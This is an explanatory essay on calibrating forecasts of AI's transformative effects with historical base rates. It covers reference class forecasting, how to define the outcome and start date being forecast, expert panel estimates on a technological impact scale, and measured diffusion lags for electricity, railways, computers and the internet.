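# Using historical technology diffusion and major upheavals to calibrate forecasts of transformative change

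## What it means to forecast from historical precedents

Forecasting from historical precedents means estimating what will happen in a new case from what happened in similar earlier cases. Insurers and transport ministries do this routinely. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence now also ask how long electricity took to reshape factories, how much a world war changed in four years, or how long empires last. They use the answers to judge how soon AI might bring transformative change, meaning change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

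Suppose a family wants to add a room to its house, and the builder estimates six months by adding up the weeks needed for foundations, walls, roof and wiring. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. The family could instead ask how long the last fifty extensions of that size in the town took, and might learn that thirty of them ran past eight months. A forecast from that record is an outside view. The fifty extensions are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster thinks the new one belongs to. The 60% that ran past eight months is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, used as a starting probability for the next one.

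An honest, competent builder can still get the estimate wrong. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) pointed out in *Intuitive Prediction* that a building is finished on time only if materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent things could go wrong, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding some slack to the schedule rarely fixes this, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the first guess. Completion times for past extensions already include delays from strikes and rain, so the family can forecast from them without having to imagine each mishap.

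One extension cannot show whether 60% was a good forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Most people are poorly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when researchers asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value typically fell outside the range in more than 25% of cases, rather than 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They see similar patterns repeatedly and learn the outcome within a day. Someone forecasting the social effects of a new technology over thirty years has neither repeated similar cases nor quick feedback.

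### Where the method came from

*Intuitive Prediction*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns outcomes in similar cases, such as how novels usually sell. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, even when they know little about the case at hand. As a result, they underestimate how long their own projects will take despite having missed many deadlines before, an error Kahneman and Tversky called the "planning fallacy".

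Their remedy was not to throw the inside view away. An expert picks a reference class, finds its average outcome m, makes an intuitive estimate x for the case at hand, and then judges how well such estimates usually track outcomes, expressed as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The corrected estimate is

m + ρ(x − m).

An editor might expect a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If she thinks she could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and she should lower her estimate to 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If she couldn't predict sales at all, she should estimate 4,000 for every book. Knowledge of the case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one might expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, so a correlation of 0.4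 makes it only 8% narrower.

Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo applied the argument to research on business risk in 1993, in "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts". The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into an administrative routine. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he illustrates it with a story of Kahneman's. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it needed between 18 and 30 more months. One member, an expert on curricula, had guessed along with the rest. When a colleague then asked him how similar teams had fared, he recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he made his first guess but had not thought to use it. The team carried on and took eight years.

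Flyvbjerg calls his version reference class forecasting. It has three steps: find a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, and place the new project in the distribution. For roads, he and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects, of which 80% had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%. A ministry willing to accept a 20% risk of overrun should therefore add 32% to its estimate, budgeting £132 million for a road estimated at £100 million. The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and reviewers soon applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters had estimated the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism. The reviewers took the same base cost of £255 million, added 57% based on the record of past rail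 projects, and got £400 million.

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg claims more confidently that, when forecasters are equally skilled, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. But he advocates a method he helped develop, and the tram example shows only how the method was used, since the final cost was not yet known. The documented size of the bias is more persuasive evidence. Rail projects in his data cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and seventy years of records show no sign of improvement. If the errors had been honest technical mistakes, they should have averaged out or shrunk as forecasting models improved.

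Details of the case can still justify departing from the historical record. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) states that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or supply robust evidence for why the risk is higher or lower. Believing that a project is special is not such evidence, since most teams in the reference class presumably believed the same about theirs.

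### Why forecasters of AI turn to history

Forecasters can compare a new road with many earlier ones, but they have no similar set of societies that built machines able to do most human work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, calls artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level) "unprecedented, making historical analogies of limited value". Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

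Forecasting from precedents is still worthwhile, partly because the alternatives are also weak. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will have transformative effects. A case with no exact precedent may also have partial ones. Kahneman and Tversky regarded some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, as "essentially unique", and thought that experts had to answer them using only information about the particular case. But they also showed that changing the question can make a forecast easier to ground in precedent. The cost of developing a novel product has no obvious reference class, but the percentage by which such projects exceed their budgets does, because otherwise unrelated projects share a tendency towards unrealistic planning.

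AI forecasters also use historical precedents. General AI has never arrived before, so they can instead measure how many years earlier technologies took to reach most of their users, how often a decade brought a major upheaval, or how long institutions of a given age went on to survive. Each measure addresses one part of the question, and forecasters still have to argue that this part is relevant.

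A standing objection to this method is that it pulls every forecast towards the average, so it will hardly ever predict anything exceptional, and transformative change is exceptional by definition. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that the method rarely predicts exceptional outcomes, but argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few of them only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. That seems right for book sales, but it is less reassuring where a single miss would matter more than many false alarms. However, the correction applies to the best guess, so a forecaster can put that guess near the average and still give an extreme outcome a 5% or 10% probability, which for many decisions matters more than the best guess.

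### The same past, opposite conclusions

People on every side of these arguments appeal to history. Sarma and colleagues set out the dispute over the speed of AI's effects. Those who expect slow change treat AI as a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, continually improving and prompting further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. They cite the economic historian Paul David's 1990 study of electrification, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for the finding that such technologies took decades to transform economies. Those who expect fast change reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that highly capable AI systems, unlike dynamos, could help to solve the problems of their own adoption.

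Writers usually cite the Industrial Revolution when arguing about how large a change will be. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will be "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). Writers cite 1914 when arguing that change can be sudden. Charles Ferguson, writing in Project Syndicate in January 2025, argued that the relevant analogy for AI weapons is the First World War, which many on both sides had expected to be relatively painless. A forecaster who doubts that established institutions will collapse soon can point to the Ottoman Empire, which lasted about six centuries and outlived many predictions of its end.

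These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Electricity is evidence about how quickly a technology spreads, the Industrial Revolution about how much can eventually change, the war about how abruptly change can come, and the empire about how long an old order can last. A change could be enormous, slow for thirty years, and then abrupt. Real disagreement remains. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of it is about history, particularly how far back to look and whether technological growth keeps accelerating, and much less of it is about the machines. I think this describes the dispute over precedents well but is too strong as a description of every dispute, since whether an AI system can solve its own adoption problems is partly a technical question.

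### Frequency, analogy and mechanism

Much of the confusion comes from using the past in three different ways without saying which.

A frequency is a count of outcomes over a defined set of cases, such as thirty late extensions out of fifty. It can support a probability if someone fixed the set before looking at the outcomes and kept the unremarkable cases in. Lists of famous examples do not meet these conditions. An essay in City Journal asserts that major technological leaps "have always transformed how people organize, live, and work", and offers the stirrup, the cannon, the printing press and the railway. This list has no denominator because it leaves out the inventions that contemporaries thought momentous but that changed little, though all four of its examples may have been transformative. The word "major" adds to the problem, since people tend to call a leap major because it transformed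 something. Sceptics make the same mistake in the other direction. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, which argues that AI's long-run effects could be very large, grants that history is "littered with predictions that everything is about to change". Turning that remark into a base rate would require collecting the predictions and counting how many came true.

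An analogy matches the present to one or a few past cases that resemble it, as Ferguson does with 1914. It can show that something is possible (people have badly misjudged the effect of new weapons before) and raise questions that a forecaster had not thought to ask. It cannot support a probability, although it feels as if it could. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, found that people rank outcomes by how well they match an impression of the case, with little regard for how common those outcomes are. A vivid resemblance to 1914 can therefore raise someone's estimate of catastrophe without any count of how often similar situations led to one. Hindsight adds to the effect. A writer in Persuasion argues that the first factories in the north of England were a clear sign of the disruption to come, and that observers who treated them as one development among many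 missed something enormous. That may be right, but the writer already knows which developments of the early nineteenth century turned out to matter most.

The third use treats the past as evidence of a causal mechanism, something that produced an effect before and would produce it again under the same conditions. The number of cases matters less than whether the cause is still at work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change largely takes this form. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, progress in a normal technology depends on lessons people can learn only through actual use, and products take time to develop and to find users. If AI progress also depends on such lessons, decades are a reasonable expectation. If AI systems can get those lessons faster or do without them, the decades that electricity took are not much of a guide. Advocates of fast change dispute that this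 mechanism will slow AI, so a longer list of slow technologies would not answer them.

A forecast that extends a pattern without explaining its cause can fail even when the pattern fits past data well. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, to the growth of internet use. He expected use to settle at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini note that use in the United States is now near 92% and still rising. The curve summarised the growth so far but included no explanation of why people were going online or what would stop the rest from following.

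The same precedent can serve in all three ways, so the uses are easy to mix up. A forecaster can count electricity as one of several general-purpose technologies, use it to illustrate how a factory owner might buy a motor and see little change for years, or study it for evidence about why reorganising work is slow. The factory owner's story alone doesn't support a conclusion such as "so there is an 80% chance that AI will take decades", because that probability needs a count of past cases. Beliefs about mechanisms also affect the counts, because forecasters decide which past cases belong in the reference class based on what they think drives change, and they disagree sharply about that choice.

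A forecaster first states which change is being forecast and the date from which to count, then measures how fast technologies have spread and how long their wider effects took to follow. The forecaster next examines extreme cases: the fastest transformations on record, the First World War as a sudden upheaval, and the Ottoman Empire as an example of long survival. The remaining steps depend on this record. They are to turn it into probabilities, choose between rival comparisons, check how earlier forecasts of this kind turned out, and adjust the result for AI.

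## Stating which change is forecast and when the clock starts

The question "How fast will AI change society?" is too vague to have a base rate in the historical record. Two people who agree on every fact might answer it in months or in decades, depending on whether they take it to be about what machines can do or about wages. Before applying any precedent, a forecaster has to choose an outcome that somebody measures, decide how much of it counts as the change, and say when the clock starts and stops.

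### Five outcomes that move at different speeds

Capability is what a system can do in a test. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use it at all. Intensity of use is how much of their activity involves it. A firm whose staff open a chatbot once a week and a firm whose staff draft every document with one are both adopters, but the second uses it far more intensively. Productivity and income are what the economy gains from this use. Laws and institutions, such as regulators, courts and schools, change on their own timetables.

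AI capabilities have recently advanced faster than experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

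Widespread adoption can lag well behind a technology's commercial launch. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling rides in self-driving cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimated that these cars made about 36,000 of the 13.6 million ride-hailing trips Americans took each day, or 0.27%.

Institutions can delay the other outcomes for years. According to figures Murphy and colleagues gave their panel, a successful drug took 10.5 years on average to go from first human trials to approval. If AI software designed an excellent molecule today and a company began trials at once, patients could expect to buy it around 2037. But institutions are not always the slowest part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that a major government would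 restrict the release of an AI model, which it could do with a single decision. Since the five outcomes have no fixed order, a precedent for one is weak evidence about another.

### How large a change counts

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later found that most readers had something much smaller in mind, partly because of popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, it published charts of human well-being and power across recorded history. The Black Death, the two world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions all changed those measures far less than the first industrial revolution did. By this standard the First World War was a sudden upheaval but not a transformative change, and a forecaster who counts it as one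 is using a lower threshold.

The charts came from Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017). He wanted measures that ran back to 1000 BCE and chose six: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy captured per person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for technology in general) and the share of people living in democracies. On his estimates, average life expectancy varied by about five years before industrialization, and its peak afterward was about 36 years higher than its peak before. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800 and had reached $6,539 by 2000.

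Muehlhauser's data are rough, but the jump is so large that they are enough to establish it. He had figures on energy and war-making only for the most developed regions of East and West, and he found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties. He also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the changes, though he admitted that this was "quite plausibly wrong". His measures are therefore good evidence of the transition's size but much weaker evidence of its cause.

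A growth threshold is simpler. A forecaster could call change transformative once an economy grows by, say, 20% a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called that rate a "dream scenario" for developing countries. An economy growing at rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2% and under four years at 20%. Statistical offices publish growth figures, so people can check the forecast. The forecaster still has to name the economy and say how long the growth must last, since a country can grow very fast for a year or two while it recovers from a slump.

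However, a growth threshold measures the speed of change, while Open Philanthropy's definition concerns its size. Muehlhauser's figures imply that world GDP per person grew by about 0.8% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1.6% from 1850 to 1900 and 2.3% in the twentieth century. The largest transition on record would therefore have missed even a 3% threshold in each of these periods, and a 20% threshold by a wide margin. Growth figures can also misrepresent welfare. Researchers writing for LSE (2022) compared GDP per person in England with a broader index of welfare. By 1800, GDP per person had improved slightly but the index had not. From 1760 to 1850, the index gained a fifth less than GDP per person. A growth threshold would also miss a catastrophe, however much it changed the world.

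### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge*, quoted at length in the blog post *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, compares technologies without relying on any one statistic. As on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level means roughly ten times the impact of the level below, and inventions at that level are about ten times rarer. Post-it notes barely reach level 6, the internet is an 8, and a technology that ended human dominance of the planet would be a 10.

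The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked its panel to place AI on this scale. The panel began with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Panel members gave a probability for each level of AI's net impact on human society by the end of 2040, compared with past technologies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent answers, from April and May 2026.

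| Level | Wording and examples for the panel | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Technology of the decade (credit cards, social media) or less | about 30% | about 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century (electricity, automobiles) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium (agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

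Because the panel's wording puts agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at level 9, levels 9 and 10 together come close to Open Philanthropy's threshold. Experts gave the two levels a combined probability of 35% in 2026, up from 32% in the summer of 2025, when the institute first asked. The match with Open Philanthropy's threshold is only approximate. Silver himself puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they could destroy humanity, though they have changed daily life in most countries far less than factories did.

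The institute also compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

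A rise of 0.2 is hard to interpret because panellists disagree about where AI stands today. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first round some placed it at level 5 or 6, as an extension of the internet, while others argued that it had already reached 7 or 8. Asking the same people twice removes part of this problem, since someone who reads the scale generously probably does so both times. But nobody will ever score these forecasts, because the institute declared the question "inherently subjective" and offered prizes for the best explanations instead. The answers can therefore show how opinion moved, but not whether the panel is well calibrated.

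The mean level also doesn't show where most of the expected impact lies. If a level-8 technology has an impact of 1, a level-10 technology has an impact of 100. The experts' 35% probability on level 8 then adds 0.35 to the expected impact, and their 11% on level 10 adds 11, about thirty times as much. Two forecasters with the same mean level could therefore expect very different amounts of change.

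### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long electricity took to transform factories, and uses 1925 as a rough end date. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet could generate a current. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882. By roughly 1910, small motors had gradually become cheap enough to fit to individual machines. The transformation took 94, 43 or 15 years, depending on which of these events is the starting point.

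The clock for AI could also start at any of three dates: 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field; 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin; or 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adding each of electricity's three lags to each of these dates gives nine forecasts of when AI will have a comparable effect.

| Lag taken from electricity | AI from 1956 | AI from 2012 | AI from 2022 |
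|---|---|---|---|
| From Faraday (94 years) | 2050 | 2106 | 2116 |
| From power stations (43 years) | 1999 | 2055 | 2065 |
| From cheap motors (15 years) | 1971 | 2027 | 2037 |

The forecasts span 145 years, and two of them had failed before ChatGPT existed. None of this spread comes from disagreement about electricity or AI.

Matching each AI milestone to a similar one in electrification still leaves room for dispute about the start date. Pairing Faraday's demonstration with the Dartmouth workshop gives 2050, and pairing the first power stations with ChatGPT gives 2065, which is fairly close. But someone who expects fast change can argue that ChatGPT is more like the cheap motor than the power station, because anyone with a phone could use it at once. Counting 15 years from ChatGPT then gives 2037. A sceptic can answer that AI has not yet had an equivalent of the cheap motor, so the 15 years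 have not begun. The two sides disagree about what held electricity back, and they can argue about that only if they state their start dates.

Forecasters often don't say which change they are forecasting or when they start the clock. One panellist quoted by Murphy and colleagues described AI as taking off after a fifty-year runway, while another judged its pace from the two and a half years since ChatGPT. A third wrote that the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change lives. If AI followed the same timeline from 2022, the full 25 to 30 years would end in about 2047 to 2052, while the 10 to 15 years after the Web would end in about 2032 to 2037.

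The end of the period is just as hard to date, as steam shows. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712. *The Hinge of Human History* (2023) quotes John Stuart Mill, who still held in 1871, 159 years later, that mechanical inventions had not begun to yield their "great changes in human destiny". Muehlhauser dates the industrial revolution to 1760–1830 but finds that most of his curves bent upwards between 1800 and 1880, so the lag from 1760 could be anywhere from 40 to 120 years.

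Open Philanthropy adds another possible stopping point, when a technology's eventual effects become locked in. It suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, long before most of them arrived, and it forecasts when the same will be true of AI. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* likewise treats level 8 as "already baked in" for AI while conceding that AI has not yet had the impact of a level-7 technology. The institute's panel, by contrast, had to estimate the impact achieved by 2040. Comparing these estimates without allowing for this difference will make them appear to disagree when they may not.

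### From a bad question to a good one

The question "How soon will AI transform work?" meets none of the requirements described so far. A forecaster could fix it by choosing intensity of use as the outcome and measuring it as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. The choice of place also matters. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* notes that a global, national or regional perspective can radically change how historians interpret the Industrial Revolution. The United States is a sensible choice because a survey-based study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis already tracks this share there.

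The threshold should be a level rather than a multiple of the current value, because estimates of that value may be revised. When Murphy and colleagues asked their panel a similar question, they gave the current share as 2%, but a later version of the research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure the panel saw but about four times the midpoint of the revised range.

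The source used to resolve a question can also distort it. Murphy and colleagues also asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The answer would depend on the Clay Mathematics Institute's reports. Many panellists pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

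Another of their questions asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose the label "rapid" for AI progress in 2030. The first version of their report gave the result, 23%, as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. This small change of wording replaced one quantity with another. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the label if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her estimate of the share should be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, which is higher than her probability of rapid progress. The institute later corrected its wording.

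To avoid these traps, the forecaster can ask, "What is the probability that people in the United States will use generative AI in at least 18% of all hours they work in 2030, according to the St. Louis Fed's study or, if the bank discontinues it, a similar study chosen by an independent panel?" The median expert's forecasts in 2025 implied a 50% chance of reaching 18% and a 75% chance of reaching 9%.

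## Measuring how fast technologies spread

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users, tends to follow an S-curve, like the one that Modis fitted to internet use. It is slow at first because few people try a new technology, and slow at the end because few people remain who might still take it up. A straight line is therefore a poor way to extrapolate from today's share when forecasting whether Americans will use generative AI in 18% of their working hours by 2030.

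### The S-curve

The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))).

Here share(t) is the proportion of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The date t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of K and is rising fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is and is roughly the yearly growth rate of adoption at the start, before the ceiling slows it.

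People usually measure the speed of diffusion by the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling K, because the curve never quite reaches zero or K. If f is the fraction of the ceiling reached, the formula rearranges to r(t − t₀) = ln(f / (1 − f)). The right-hand side rises from −ln 9 at 10% to ln 9 at 90%, a difference of 2 ln 9 = ln 81 ≈ 4.39, so the time between the two points is ln(81)/r. This is about ten years at a rate of 0.44 a year and about twenty at 0.22.

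The time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its adoption ceiling doesn't measure how high that ceiling is. Milking machines, for example, could cover that range in five years even though only dairy farmers have a use for them.

### What pushes the curve upwards

The economist Zvi Griliches made the S-curve a standard tool with his 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. He measured the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed and fitted a logistic curve to the data for each area. He then sought to explain when hybrid corn began to spread in each area, how fast it spread, and the share at which it leveled off.

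His explanation was mostly about money. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different growing conditions, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell most, so suitable seed reached Alabama later than Iowa. Once the seed was on sale, the speed and final level of adoption depended largely on how much more a farmer earned by switching. Seed companies' decisions were therefore partly responsible for Alabama's late start, and a forecaster who attributed it to cautious farmers would have misjudged what was needed to speed up adoption.

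Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, proposed a different mechanism in 1969. In his model some people buy a product on their own initiative and others buy because earlier buyers have influenced them. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The term 1 − F is the share of eventual buyers who have not yet bought. The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which they buy unprompted, and qF is the rate added by the influence of existing owners. Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. At launch, people buy at a rate of 2% a year. When half of the eventual buyers have bought, the rest buy at a rate of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22% a year. Sales peak after about seven years, and adoption takes nearly ten years to rise from 10% to 90%. If p were zero, the equation would become the logistic curve with r equal to q, but the first purchase would have to come from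 outside the model.

Economists have since added more explanations. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo sort them into two groups. In one, adopters influence each other, either by passing on information, as in Bass's model, or by competing away the gains left for late adopters. In the other, firms differ, and each adopts once the technology is worth its cost to that firm. More firms therefore adopt as the technology improves or gets cheaper.

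All of these mechanisms can produce an S-curve, so a good fit does not show which one is at work. That matters a great deal for forecasting. If people were slow to use AI because they hadn't heard of it, that delay would already be nearly over. If firms are waiting until AI is worth the trouble, the pace of adoption depends on price and quality, and a big enough improvement could speed it up at any point.

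### Two centuries of adoption lags

An S-curve describes the spread of one technology in one place, so a forecaster needs many of them to get a base rate. The best-known collection is in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies include steamships, railways, the telegraph, electricity, cars, aircraft, MRI scanners, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

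Comin and Hobijn estimated when countries adopted technologies from data on use, such as tonnes of shipping, kilowatt-hours and numbers of cars, because hardly any country recorded when a technology such as the telephone was first used. In their model, the logarithm of the quantity in use depends on the country's income, on a steady trend and on a term proportional to ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. This term climbs steeply just after T and then flattens, so a country where use is still rising steeply probably adopted later than one where it has levelled off. They estimated the shape of the curve from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the value of T that best fitted each other country. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption years were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These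 are lags of 25 to 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

The method often fails. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the working version of the article, had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs. In nearly a third of them, the estimates implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these pairs and some with imprecise estimates, leaving 836. The average lag in this version was 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. The table shows eight of the technologies. Its American lags are calculated from the reported difference between the United States and the average.

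| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | US lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 35 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The United States has a lag of 20 years for electricity, even though it used commercial electricity from the first day. The invention date is the opening of the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. The lag therefore describes later growth, which looks like that of a country that started in 1902, rather than the wait for first use.

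Newer technologies have much shorter adoption lags. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag fell by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, and that the rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950. They noted that this could not continue forever. If the trend continued from the internet's lag of eight years, the lag would reach zero for a technology invented in about 2002 and be negative for anything newer. Fink and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the decline as a percentage, and find that the lag shortens by about 1.1% for each later year of invention.

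Part of the decline in average lags arises because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003 and include a country-technology pair only if it has more than ten years of figures. The average therefore omits a country that adopted the internet in 2008. No country could have had an internet lag of more than 20 years, whereas a steamship lag could in principle have reached 215. This is survivorship bias, since the averages cover only the cases that made it into the record. The bias affects the American column less, because the United States adopted almost everything early. Lags fall there too, but by less and much less steadily, and the telephone's lag is shorter than the internet's. The acceleration is probably real, but the averages exaggerate it.

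Recent inventions do not always spread quickly either. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, with some series running to 2023, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 2 years for fourth-generation mobile networks but 56 years for solar power, counting from the silicon cell of 1954. Electric cars took 37 years from a General Motors prototype of 1973, almost as long as the 39 years that cars took from 1885. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in Comin and Hobijn's lags, and differences between countries for only 18%, so knowing what kind of technology AI resembles helps a forecaster more than knowing which country is adopting it. Their overall average of 45 years is not a suitable forecast for AI in the United States, because it combines cases as different as ships in Nigeria and telephones in the United States and measures the time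 until diffusion starts rather than until it ends.

### Arrival and intensity

A country can get a technology early and hardly use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured arrival time separately from amount of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They observed that the growth curves for a technology, such as telephone lines relative to GDP, have much the same shape in every country but different positions on the graph. A curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country uses less of it at every stage, even after allowing for the country's income.

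Over two hundred years, the lag between a technology's arrival in rich and poor countries shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used it grew. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri calculated that these two trends could account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820, though there are further delays between adopting a technology and its effect on income.

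In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic S-curve when measured by how much people use them. The share of households with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the amount of electricity they use has no obvious ceiling, because a connected household can go on to buy a refrigerator, an air conditioner and an electric car.

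Some people claim that mobile technology has reversed the divergence. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones. But for mobile networks they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, while for older technologies they count things like electricity generated or cars on the road. The 4G figure is good evidence that companies put up masts in poor countries quickly, but much weaker evidence that people there use the networks more.

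Early figures for AI look more like the older pattern. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They calculated an index by dividing each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so 1 means average use. People in more than 150 countries were already using Claude, so it had arrived almost everywhere within a few years, but the index ranged widely, from 7 in Israel and 4.57 in Singapore to 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. One company's customers are an imperfect sample, and the index will understate AI use in countries where people prefer a rival chatbot.

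### AI beside the computer and the internet

Appel and colleagues also compare AI with earlier technologies. In the United States, 40% of employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American homes to have a computer. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, a comparison based on work by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Rural electrification was slower than any of these, with electricity reaching farms more than 30 years after it reached cities.

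On this evidence, AI is the fastest of the group, and only a large error would change the order. The size of its lead is less certain because the figures count different things. A family that owned a computer in 1990 had spent a good deal of money on it, while an employee who uses AI at work may have typed a few questions into a free website on a computer bought for other reasons. The comparison also dates each technology from its consumer launch rather than from the first research.

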